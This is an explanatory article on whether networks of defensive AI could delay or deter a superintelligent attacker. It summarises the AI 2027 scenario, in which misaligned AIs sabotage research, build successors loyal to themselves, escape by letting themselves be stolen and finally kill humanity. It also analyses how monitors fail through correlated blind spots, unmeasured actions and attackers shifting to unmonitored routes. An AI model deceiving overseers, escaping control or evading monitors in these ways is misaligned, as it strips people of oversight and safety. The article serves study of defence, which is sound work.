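# Automated mutual defence against a superintelligent attacker

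## What is being proposed, and what would count as success?

Automated mutual defence is a proposal from AI safety for protecting people and institutions against a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every cognitive task. Hospitals, banks, power companies, governments and households would each run defensive AI, meaning systems that prevent, detect or investigate attacks on their owners, or repair the damage. None of these systems would match the strongest AI in the world, but they would share warnings and fixes and help each other. Proponents hope that together they could slow or deter an attacker that would beat any one of them. The attacker might be working for a person or a state, but most writing on the proposal concerns one that works for itself because it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those its developers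 intended.

Much depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. If blocking an attack takes a tenth of the resources needed to mount it, defenders with a fifth of the attacker's resources can hold out, but if blocking takes ten times as much, they lose even with five times the attacker's resources. The balance varies by target, so software could be easy to defend while people are hard to protect from disease, or the other way round. Advanced AI can reduce the resources needed for both attack and defence.

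### The scenario behind the debate

Most of the current argument goes back to *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast written as a story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. In the "race" ending, one of two, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging research that might expose its real goals. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and generals and argues for a military build-up. China's leading AI, also misaligned, does the same in Beijing, and by the end of 2028 AI-run industrial zones are producing a million robots a month.

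In 2029 the two systems broker a peace between their countries, centred on an agreement to replace both systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1. Consensus-1 has the goals of the two misaligned systems it replaces, but the governments believe its goal is for both nations to flourish. It has no rival left, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

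In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, published *My response to AI 2027*. He doubts the scenario's timeline but accepts it for the sake of argument, and disputes its last step. He objects that the leading AI acquires "godlike economic and destructive powers" while everyone else's capabilities "stay in roughly the same place". Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing, and even mind uploading, by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put some sensors, lamps and air filters into buildings. He considers attacks through disease, software and persuasion, and concludes that the attacker is not assured of winning by any of them, provided that it does not already control local security forces, everyone's computers and what people read.

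Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, sees no contradiction. In his scenario, the leading companies spend 2028 buying, absorbing or crushing their competitors. The wonderful technologies arrive, but nearly all the systems that develop them belong to OpenBrain or its Chinese counterpart and pursue misaligned goals.

That resolves the inconsistency. It also moves the dispute from technology to ownership, where the two men agree more than they first appear to. Buterin himself writes that defence is unrealistic in worlds "where one actor gets very far ahead". They still disagree about whether anyone independent will be left to build the defences.

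AI Futures Project, which produced the original scenario, has since published one in which the leading company has closer competitors. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American rivals that trail it by only a month, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. A rival's model tests Agent-4 and grows confident that it is misaligned. Although the results look ambiguous to human experts, the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. By then, Agent-4 has deliberately let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and it then spreads around the world.

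### Older versions of the idea

The idea that machines might guard people against other machines is about forty years old. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) worried about nanotechnology, the building of things atom by atom, and in particular about tiny machines that copy themselves. He thought no fixed wall would hold against them forever, so he proposed an "active shield", an automated defence that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Later in the book, he extended the term to any automated system "designed to protect without threatening".

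Drexler's confidence came from precedent, such as immune systems holding off viruses, police holding off criminals, and courts restraining other institutions. Defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. He inferred that because institutions keep other institutions in check, "AI systems can control AI systems".

The conditions he attached are less encouraging for a weak defender. Each of his precedents, he notes, "pits similar systems against each other". His shields also belong to whoever is ahead. He imagines a leading power running automated engineers a million times faster than human ones for a year, and so building its shield on "a million years' worth of engineering advance", while its enemies have only what they can gather in secret. He offers very little hope to a country that far behind, since with advanced AI "a lag of a single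 day could be fatal". He also thinks that offence would have the advantage at first, because a dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than the system that stops it, as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

About three decades later, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann asked in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* who would guard the shield. They proposed a "mutually-watching system of watchers" that would monitor its own parts as well as the outside world and act at once against any part that malfunctioned. They called the aim mutually assured survival. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a Foresight Institute book chapter, develops the same design. The parts are "mutually suspicious", and if one goes rogue, the rest must have enough force to stop it.

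For AI, Peterson and colleagues want many systems serving many different people, with none able to dominate. They reason that designers with enough control to set a superintelligence's goals can also stop it from taking over alone, and should do so. This is a fair point against anyone who is confident of setting the goals correctly, but it doesn't help designers who lack that control, such as OpenBrain's staff. Peterson and colleagues also acknowledge that a country that finishes its shield early might strike before the others finish theirs, and they "see no simple answer" to that.

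The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun put the idea more bluntly in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes. If somebody builds a malevolent general AI, LeCun says, others need only build a narrow AI whose single purpose is to destroy it. He argues that the narrow AI would win because it puts everything into one task, while the attacker has to spend part of its effort on taking over the world. This mechanism is real, but the argument requires both systems to have the same computing resources, and LeCun ends with a mock tag that marks the passage as not really serious. Sam Altman of OpenAI expressed a similar view in a remark that appears in the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*. He thought it far more likely that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor than that one AI would be a billion times more powerful than everything else.

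Buterin reached the subject through what he calls defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that protect people. The idea grew out of his late-2023 essay "My techno-optimism". In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the two fears behind the essay, that AI kills everyone and that people try to prevent this by setting up an all-powerful organisation they can never escape. He also raised a doubt that his critics now put to him, that if progress comes in sudden leaps, whoever leaps first may gain a permanent lead.

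For most of its history, the idea of automated mutual defence concerned defenders who were ahead of the attacker or roughly level with it. The claim that a weaker side could defend itself is newer and harder to establish, and Drexler and LeCun offer little support for it.

### How it differs from other plans

The usual plan for superintelligence is alignment, which means giving the AI goals that people can live with. Mutual defence is for the case where alignment has failed in the most powerful system. Buterin still wants alignment research as well, and he wants slower progress, since superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. Mutual defence also still depends on alignment, because the defensive systems have to be loyal to their owners, and Kokotajlo points out that in the race ending "humanity never figures out how to make AIs loyal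 to anyone".

A developer can also try to confine its own dangerous AI by monitoring it, limiting what it can access and keeping it off outside networks. Mutual defence operates outside the company and assumes that the AI has escaped or that its owners have released it, as happens at OpenBrain. Peterson and colleagues argue against relying on confinement alone because, even if the first general AI is kept in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build one will spread and somebody will eventually release theirs.

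Deterrence between governments has to work earlier, before a superintelligence exists. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out in 2025, a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. That threat is meant to influence people, whereas mutual defence has to change the superintelligence's own calculations by making targets hard to harm. The Foresight Institute describes a danger closely related to the sabotage plan, which is that a government has a reason to attack first once it believes a rival's AI is about to win outright, even if the belief is false.

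Mutual defence can be protective, making targets harder to harm without acting against the attacker, or pursuing, finding the attacker and disabling it wherever it runs. Buterin mostly wants protection, with more "armor the sheep" and less "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that a worldwide hunt would need a dominant power to run it, and that a powerful AI could capture that apparatus and turn it on the people it was guarding. Peterson and colleagues describe a shield that goes further than Buterin wants, since it would hold "an effective monopoly of force".

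### Four grades of success

People who argue about whether such a defence would work often have different results in mind. It helps to separate four:

- Delay: the attack takes longer than it otherwise would, but still succeeds.
- Deterrence: the attacker holds back, because the chance that its attack would at least partly fail is too high.
- Survival: the attack comes and does terrible damage, but enough people and institutions remain to carry on.
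- Defeat: the defenders disable the attacker or bring it under control for good.

Buterin mainly wants deterrence. He expects a war fought with biological weapons to be "extremely dangerous" whatever anyone does, and sets "a bar much lower than clean victory". He thinks a high probability of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. Kokotajlo accepts that, given Buterin's preconditions, the countermeasures could rule out a single knockout blow, but he does not accept that they would stop Consensus-1 from winning the war that followed. He writes that France would need more than a power grid that a superintelligence cannot hack, because it would also have to beat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies.

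Whether deterrence holds depends on what the attacker stands to lose. Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *V* the value of success to the attacker, *L* its loss if the attack fails, and *W* the value of carrying on without attacking. Attacking pays when

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *W*, which is the same as *p* > (*W* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*).

With invented values of 100 for *V*, 50 for *L* and 80 for *W*, the attacker needs to be about 87% sure of success before it moves. If its owners are about to switch it off, *W* drops to zero, and a one-in-three chance is enough. A defence that deters an AI in no danger of being switched off may therefore fail to deter one that is about to be. The AI Futures Project scenario describes a similar case, though with an escape instead of an attack. Agent-4 at first intends to keep its scheming hidden, but starts its escape once it sees that its time at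 OpenBrain may be running out.

In the race ending, deterrence works, at least for a while. In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds back because people could still probably "pull the plug". This gives Buterin some support, since a serious risk of failure deters even the superintelligence in his opponents' scenario. But Agent-5 uses the time to entrench itself. By 2030 its successor, Consensus-1, commands the factories and the weapons and would lose much less from a failed attack, so *L* is much smaller. Consensus-1 waits too, because every gain in power improves its odds, and most people take the quiet as proof that its makers solved alignment. Years of peace would therefore be weak evidence that deterrence was working, because an attacker that is waiting for better odds behaves the same way as one that has given up.

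Survival has a similar problem. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, imagines well-equipped survivors in a bunker and asks what they do next. They can't build an economy to rival the attacker's without revealing themselves and becoming a target. If that is right, survival without some route to recovery is only a long delay. Buterin does not claim that protective measures could defeat the attacker outright.

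### What the time is for

Delay may be the easiest grade to reach, but it is worth little on its own. An example that Drexler uses to explain reliability shows why. A bridge needs five cables to hold it up. Each cable breaks about once a year, at random, and a crew can replace a broken one in a day. With one spare cable, the bridge lasts about ten years, because it falls only if a second cable breaks before the crew has replaced the first. With five spares, it lasts more than ten million years.

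Without the repair crew, a bridge with one spare cable falls at the second break, after a little over four months on average (1/6 + 1/5 of a year). With five spares it falls at the sixth, after about ten months. The extra cables, which added millions of years when the crew was making repairs, now add less than six months. The same arithmetic applies to barriers against an attacker, which are worse off in one way, because cables break at random and an attacker chooses where to attack. Unless defenders patch holes and restore systems faster than the attacker opens new holes, adding barriers only delays a breach.

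Delay also helps the attacker. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy doubles in a year or less. At that rate, a two-year delay would leave Consensus-1 with at least four times the industry it started with, so the defenders would gain from the delay only if they improved faster than that.

Besides making repairs, defenders could use the time to cut the attacker off from the computers, power and factories it depends on. To do that, people must know they are under attack and still be able to shut those things off. In the race ending, they keep that ability until about the end of 2027, which the story describes as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of control. A few weeks of delay then could have helped more than years of delay in 2030.

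The remaining use for the time is to wait for a stronger ally. Kokotajlo grants that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack fast enough. In *AI 2027*'s summary of its "slowdown" ending, an American superintelligence that obeys its overseers is stronger than China's misaligned one and gives it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Delay is most useful when a trustworthy system is a few months from catching up. In the "race" ending, no such system is coming, and the only two AIs strong enough to check each other have already merged.

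## How would separate defenders work as one system?

To repair damage faster than an attacker causes it, defenders have to watch their systems, recognise an attack, warn each other, isolate whatever the attacker has reached, fix the flaw and restore service. Companies already automate parts of this. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) compares defensive AI to an immune system, because it learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to departures from it. Banks use this method to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

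### One attack on three institutions

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a grid operator all use the same supplier's remote maintenance software, and an attacker has broken into it. The bank's defensive AI monitors payments and staff accounts, the hospital's monitors patient records and medical devices, and the grid operator's monitors voltages and commands sent to substations.

How often defenders check for problems matters as much as how well they check. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider a trading system that starts drifting towards a limit it will cross in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem with confidence, which leaves time to step in. By the same formula, a monitor that checks every 30 seconds needs more than 17 minutes, so it would be too late to prevent the crossing, as would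 a person who reads a daily report.

The three institutions help each other most in recognising the attack. To use invented numbers, suppose that odd behaviour in maintenance software is an attack about one time in a thousand, and that each institution sees something twenty times more likely during an attack than on an ordinary day. The bank alone would put the chance of an attack at 2%, too low to justify shutting anything down. Adding the hospital's evidence raises it to 29%, and adding the grid operator's raises it to 89%. The calculation works only if the three make their mistakes independently.

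The bank's system then sends the others a warning with a list of signs to look for and a digital signature that proves who sent it. If people did this by email, an analyst would have to write the notice, a lawyer might have to clear it, and the grid operator's engineer might not read it until the next morning. An automated warning arrives in seconds, and the recipients' systems can start searching their own records at once.

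Isolation is harder to automate because it disrupts each institution in a different way. The bank can hold large payments for an hour with little harm. The hospital can disconnect its devices from the supplier but must keep the ventilators running. The grid operator may have to put a substation under local control, since switching it off could cause a blackout. So it makes sense to let any member send a warning and have each decide in advance how its own systems will respond.

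Isolation is less disruptive if the network has already been divided into sealed compartments. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, an intrusion that reaches 80% of an undivided network reaches only 5% of one split into sixteen compartments. The benefit disappears if the attacker can enter all sixteen separately, so compartments that share login credentials or suppliers give little protection. In this example, the shared supplier has already let the attacker into three institutions.

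The bank employs the most programmers, so it probably finds the flaw and writes a fix first. That saves the other two the days they would have spent looking. Each still has to test the fix on its own equipment, because a faulty patch that is only a nuisance when it crashes a payments page can kill someone if it crashes a ventilator. Small organisations benefit most from shared repairs but are the least able to install them. Nouri argues that small utilities, schools and local governments will need tested tools, instructions and public support.

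The defenders first restore the services that others depend on. Power comes first because the hospital's generators and the bank's batteries can run for only a limited time. The grid operator can also tell the hospital when to expect power, which helps doctors decide which patients to move. Each institution reinstalls its software from copies made before the intrusion. Another member's system then checks the result, because an attacker that still controlled the hospital's software could make it report that nothing was wrong. Software cannot shorten some delays, such as the months it can take to replace a destroyed transformer.

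### Buterin's three preconditions

The example assumes that the three institutions are still free to defend themselves. Buterin makes the success of his countermeasures depend on three conditions:

- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the attacker does not control all of them.
- The attacker cannot hack the defences of every other country or city and disable them immediately.
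- The attacker does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defence.

He thinks the condition about local control "could go both ways". Some police forces answer to a national command and others to a city. But today's arrangements may not matter much if AI forces governments to rebuild their security services. Governments could all come to depend on one contractor, such as Palantir, or they could choose systems that combine local development with open-source technology.

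Lukas Finnveden, replying under Kokotajlo's post, doubts that AI-run police could hold out against an AI-run national army. He sees more hope in variety within the army, since a government may well buy military AI from several companies and so have units that run on different systems. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could build forces that would survive all of OpenBrain's AIs being misaligned, but he predicts that it wouldn't, because this would slow it down against China, its leaders would already have decided that the AIs were trustworthy, and the AIs would be lobbying those leaders. His objection is strong in the *AI 2027* story, where one company supplies everything important, but weaker where governments have signed contracts with several suppliers before anyone trusts a single AI that much.

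The conditions are also likely to fail together. If every police force and power company buys its defensive AI from one supplier, an attacker that controls the supplier gains control of the local authorities and their defences at once. Warnings depend on the condition about information, because an alert doesn't help if its recipients believe that anyone preparing defences is a criminal. Buterin worries that people could come to believe this.

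### Why copies of one monitor add little

The bank, the hospital and the grid operator reached 89% confidence by treating their evidence as independent. If all three run the same detection model, an attack that looks normal to one may look normal to all of them, and three reports of "nothing unusual" give little more evidence than one.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Cleveland Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, call this a "defensive monoculture". In their model, each monitor's reading contains some error. Part of the error is its own, and part is common to every monitor built on the same underlying AI. The defenders average the readings of *N* monitors. If σ² is the variance of one monitor's error and *r* is the correlation between any two monitors' errors, the variance of the average is

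σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

With independent monitors, *r* is zero and the variance approaches zero as *N* grows. If *r* is above zero, the variance never falls below *r*σ², however many monitors the defenders add. Any number of copies therefore reduces the variance by no more than 1/*r* independent monitors would. At a correlation of 0.2, a million copies reduce it by less than five independent monitors would, and at 0.5 by less than two would.

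This limit applies only to attacks in the monitors' shared blind spot, and it slows detection of them without preventing it. Attacks that no monitor measures are worse. Nagaraj and Lee describe monitors that count an AI agent's destructive operations without recording what those operations destroy. An agent that switched from destroying scratch files to destroying the main copy, while keeping the count steady, would never set off an alarm, and adding more monitors of this kind would not help.

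Real defenders could act whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, instead of averaging their readings. That would help if the monitors differed, but identical monitors would still miss the same things.

Buying defensive AIs from different companies reduces the risk of shared weaknesses, but by less than one might expect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they come to process information in similar ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from many pairs of models that more capable models make more correlated errors. If that trend continues, the best defensive AIs will also be the most likely to miss the same attack.

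Defenders may gain more from monitoring different things than from using different brands of AI. An attacker who falsifies a bank's records has not changed the voltage on a power line. The grid operator's instruments are therefore useful to the bank even if both organisations run the same AI, provided the readings reach that AI by a route the attacker doesn't control.

Defenders can test for some shared blind spots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes giving five fraud-detection agents the same transactions, some involving kinds of fraud absent from their training data, and checking whether all five confidently approve the same fraudulent ones. Passing this test wouldn't rule out other shared blind spots, because the testers have to think of the new frauds and a superintelligence could think of others.

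Variety also makes repairs harder to share. The bank's fix helped the hospital only because both used the same maintenance software. A network whose members have nothing in common would be hard to bring down with one flaw, but each member would have to write its own fixes.

### Prevention or detection

In their advice on spending, Nagaraj and Lee distinguish detection, which means monitoring and responding, from prevention, which means removing a dangerous ability before anyone can use it. For example, a hospital practises prevention if its maintenance software has no means of changing a ventilator's settings, whoever asks. They conclude that only prevention reduces the risk of irreversible catastrophic harm.

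Their proof assumes that the irreversible act takes no time and that monitoring does not change how often it happens. If such acts occur at a rate Λ, the chance of at least one in a period *T* is

1 − e^(−Λ*T*).

The formula has no term for monitoring. At a rate of one act every twenty years, the chance of at least one act in a decade is 39%, however many monitors the bank has.

The conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, so its importance depends on how many harmful acts are instantaneous. A bank can make large payments final only after an hour, or only after a second person confirms them. Nagaraj and Lee recognise this and count such delays as prevention. But an hour's delay helps only if something is monitoring the payments during that hour, so in practice the two kinds of defence depend on each other more than the conclusion suggests.

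They also argue that detection pushes attackers towards worse attacks. In their model, the attacker knows the defences and divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the defenders can monitor and one they can't. In their example, heavy spending on detection raises the share of effort on the unmonitored route from 14% to 99.8%, and the harm done through it from 0.15 to 0.40 in the model's units. However, total harm falls from about 1.08 to 0.40. Detection makes matters worse overall only if each unit of harm through the unmonitored route is at least 3.7 times as bad as a unit through the monitored one. That could well be true if the monitored route leads to stolen money and the unmonitored one to a permanent loss of control.

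The assumption that an attacker has a fixed amount of effort fits a criminal gang better than a superintelligence that can run more copies of itself. Such a superintelligence would work both the monitored and unmonitored routes as hard as it liked. Detection on one route would then divert very little effort to the other, but the unmonitored route would be fully dangerous from the start, which is another reason to close it.

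Nagaraj and Lee also calculate how capable an attacker must be before defenders should spend nothing on detection. This threshold rises steeply with the defender's budget, from a capability of 2.46 for a budget of 1 to 18.2 for a budget of 2. All of these figures are illustrative, and none comes from a real bank or attack. The useful lesson is that a poor hospital should remove dangerous access before it buys more monitoring, while a rich bank can afford both.

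### What companies had built by late 2026

*The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) describes an industry that increasingly relies on AI to find threats, test defences and patch software. Microsoft, Cisco, Google and CrowdStrike have introduced AI models for security work, and Palo Alto Networks sells a service that uses several models to find flaws and recommend fixes. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models got in the way.

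In September, the chip company NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, which involves more than 100 other companies. One component, OpenShell, sits between an AI agent and everything the agent might use. According to NVIDIA, it denies access by default, grants only the permissions a declared task needs, and enforces these rules outside the agent, where the agent's output cannot influence them. NVIDIA also says the tool can contain a rogue agent in milliseconds (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*).

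Denying access by default helps defenders block methods of attack they haven't foreseen. An AI executive whom Bomey and Sabin cite compares controlling a powerful model to stopping a teenager from sneaking out at night. Parents can forbid the doors, the garage and the windows, but they won't think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall. A list of permitted exits rules out the bulldozer without anyone having to imagine it, but it only works if the attacker can't break the controls that enforce it.

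Against a superior attacker, the platform would do less than its name implies. It controls only the agents that a company chooses to run on it, so it would not control a superintelligence running on the attacker's own computers. If the attacker hijacked one of the bank's agents, OpenShell would still limit what that agent could do, which is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense. Quarantine within milliseconds would help less, because that time is measured from when something marks the agent as suspicious, and a capable attacker would try to look ordinary.

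A widely shared platform also makes an attractive target. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the gain from attacking a shared system grows with the number of institutions that depend on it, while the cost of the attack stays the same. With their example figures, an attacker that wants money attacks the shared system once 36 institutions rely on it, and one that mainly wants to do harm attacks it once five do. The same reasoning applies to the channel that carries warnings and fixes in a mutual defence network, since whoever controls it can suppress the warnings or send false fixes.

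Companies have also proposed a common framework for reporting incidents and preserving records, which Bomey and Sabin liken to a flight recorder for AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee list related schemes from regulators, such as the European Union's DORA rules for financial firms, the American CIRCIA law on critical infrastructure, and a standard reporting format from the Financial Stability Board. Such records help most when an attacker fails several times before it succeeds, because defenders can learn from each attempt. They would be far less useful against a first attack that succeeded everywhere at once, or against an attacker that could alter them.

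### Why members might hold back

One institution's security also benefits others, so each has a reason to spend too little on it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a firm pays to prevent the damage that would come back to it but ignores the damage it would pass on. In a simulated network of 200 firms, a compulsory standard set at the best level for everyone cuts expected harm by 39%. Meetings and goodwill would not change what firms spend in the model, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do.

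A mutual defence network could threaten to withhold alerts and fixes from members that neglect their own security, an option the model leaves out. But those members would then be easier to break into, and the attacker could use them to reach everyone else, so the other members might be reluctant to carry out the threat.

Free riding also helps explain why defences tend to arrive late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, asks people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. The example shows that the technology for a defence can exist without anyone paying for the defence in advance. But one missing product proves little about hospitals and power grids, whose owners know they are targets.

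False alarms cause more disruption as the network grows. If each of 1,000 members raised one false alarm a year, and every alarm made every member isolate itself for ten minutes, each member would spend almost seven days a year isolated. Requiring a second alarm from another member within ten minutes would cut this to about 19 false isolations a year, or roughly three hours. That works only if the members' mistakes are independent, and copies of one model would tend to raise the same false alarm together. Waiting for confirmation also gives a real attacker up to ten extra minutes.

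Using different models would not remove this danger. Nagaraj and Lee show that AI agents which rely more on each other's judgement under stress can all act the same way at once, even if they have no model in common. An attacker could exploit this by faking an emergency that prompts the defenders to shut down their own services. Members can limit the damage by responding to a single unconfirmed warning with closer watching and requiring stronger evidence for isolation.

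A useful alert may also expose secrets, such as a bank's weaknesses or a hospital's patient data. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw in systems that have not installed it. Bomey and Sabin report that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents when the public knew of only dozens. Members could share the signs of an attack but not the underlying records, which would protect patients and customers but give other members less evidence to check.

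### Pacts among states

One country's defences can look to another like preparation for war. A state that could keep its electricity and hospitals running through any retaliation would have less to fear from starting a conflict, so its rivals might arm themselves in response. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is milder for air filters, which threaten nobody, than for a system that enters foreign computers to disable hostile AI.

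Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare to withstand the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever country develops it first. They do not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. Their paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation, draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It recommends a more resilient AI industry and the means to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces.

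A much more demanding proposal would extend the sabotage threat of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction into a pact among many states. An international body would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI into a few secure facilities. That body and the member governments could each monitor the work there and halt it, through means ranging from shared off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state. Spreading the power to stop AI projects among many governments is meant to keep any one of them, or the body itself, from dominating the rest.

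The pact would do more against a superintelligence if it worked, because it could stop an attacker from being built. But it needs rivals to join and comply. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them, and AI may become easier to hide as better methods reduce the computing power it needs. AGI Rideout needs no rival's consent, so one country could start immediately. But it concerns conflict between states, and resilience against an enemy's AI-enabled army may not be enough against an AI that has turned on every state at once.

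The pact could also weaken mutual defence. If the most capable defensive AIs ran in the same few facilities as everything else, an attacker that captured those facilities would remove the strongest defenders too. Buterin prefers to spread AI capabilities widely, but he also favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to slow risky development. He notes that many of the technologies for securing defenders' hardware would also help inspectors verify such a treaty. He expects military agencies to push hard for an exemption, and warns that granting one could increase the danger because he considers actors close to the military the main source of risk.

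## Can a weaker defender delay a stronger attacker?

A superintelligent attacker would plan, program and persuade better than any defender, however well the defenders organised themselves. The argument that they could still delay it starts from the fact that some things are impossible at any level of intelligence.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. They write that even this system would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physics and the theory of computation limit every machine.

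Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two researchers at RAND, want to build defences on those constraints. Their paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* proposes treating a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other adversary, by writing down exactly what it can do, looking for building blocks that it can't break, and combining these into systems that people can still use. They call this a hypothesis and don't promise perfect protection. They hope that each barrier will make the attacker use time, computing power or energy, and give the defenders another chance to notice it.

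### Limits that hold at any level of intelligence

Cryptography has the cleanest example. In a one-time pad, Alice and Bob share a secret string of random bits, the key *k*, which is as long as the message *m*. Alice adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying (so 1 + 1 = 0) and sends the result:

*c* = *m* ⊕ *k*

Bob adds the key again and gets the message back. An eavesdropper sees only *c*. For every possible message *m*′ of the same length, exactly one key, *c* ⊕ *m*′, would have encrypted it to *c*. All keys were equally likely, so *c* contains no information about which of these messages was sent. If the message has four letters, one key decrypts *c* to WAIT and another decrypts it to FIRE, and even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the eavesdropper choose between them.

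That guarantee covers the message only from when Alice encrypts it until Bob decrypts it, so an attacker can get around the pad by stealing the key, reading Bob's screen or talking Bob into helping. It fails if the key isn't truly random or if Alice uses it twice, because adding the two intercepted texts cancels the key and leaves a mixture of the two messages that an analyst can often untangle. Even when the guarantee holds, an attacker who can guess part of a message can alter that part on its way to Bob.

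Vermeer and Heitzenrater work through such a contest with an AI adversary they call AIvan. As AIvan gains abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders, Alice and Bob, move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals, switch to ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers, and finally adopt the one-time pad. They can also split a secret among several people. Moving the keys and shielding the equipment don't strengthen the cipher, but they protect the places where an attack is more likely. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, expects AI to invalidate the assumptions around a hard limit more often than it breaks the limit.

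One-time pads are inconvenient because somebody has to deliver a key as long as all the messages the two parties will ever send. A hospital couldn't do this for all its traffic, but a grid operator might do it for the few commands that can black out a city. A thousand commands a day of 100 bytes each, for ten years, would use 365 megabytes of key, which fits on a cheap memory card.

Most encryption in daily use relies on a weaker kind of limit. The key is short, and an eavesdropper could find it by trying every possibility, but this would take too long. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an eavesdropper testing 10³⁰ a second would need around 10³⁹ years. That calculation only rules out trying keys one by one, and nobody has proved that there is no faster method.

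In October 2026, AI refuted one such belief, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, a standard problem in which a computer must decide whether any true-or-false assignment to *n* variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Since 1999, computer scientists had conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some fixed *c* above zero, and they had derived many other results from this. But an algorithm in an OpenAI paper needs a number of steps whose exponent grows only as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), according to the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* can be right. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards, and a simpler one appeared within a month, as Cook (2026) reports in *An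 elementary refutation of ETH*.

The discovery doesn't speed up any computation that anyone could run. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. But researchers had relied on the conjecture for 27 years, so defenders should trust a proved limit, such as the one behind the one-time pad, more than one that nobody has yet disproved.

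Prediction has limits too. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold each day, measuring a million times more precisely extends accurate forecasts by only six days. Heat and quantum effects also prevent perfect measurement. AI Impacts concludes in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some important facts about the future are unknowable even with arbitrarily high intelligence. An attacker whose plan depends on how thousands of people react over several months therefore probably can't work everything out beforehand. It has to watch and adjust, which gives defenders something to detect. But it may instead choose a plan that works however people react, so unpredictability makes only some attacks less reliable.

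### How layers add up

Few real defences come with a mathematical guarantee. A firewall or a guard will sometimes fail, so defenders build a layered defence, with several imperfect barriers in a row. Suppose that an attempt gets past each barrier with probability *p*, and that getting past one doesn't change its odds at the next. It passes two with probability *p*², and all *L* of them with probability *p*^*L*. An attacker that makes *N* independent attempts can then expect this many breaches:

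*N* × *p*^*L*

To keep the expected number at or below some tolerable level ε, defenders need

*L* ≥ ln(*N*/ε) / ln(1/*p*).

Suppose an attacker makes a million attempts and defenders tolerate 0.01 expected breaches, which is about a 1% chance that anything gets through. The defenders need eight layers if each one stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, and 175 if each stops only 10%.

| Chance of passing one layer (*p*) | Layers needed against a million attempts | Extra layers for each tenfold rise in attempts |
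|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 175 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1,833 | 229 |

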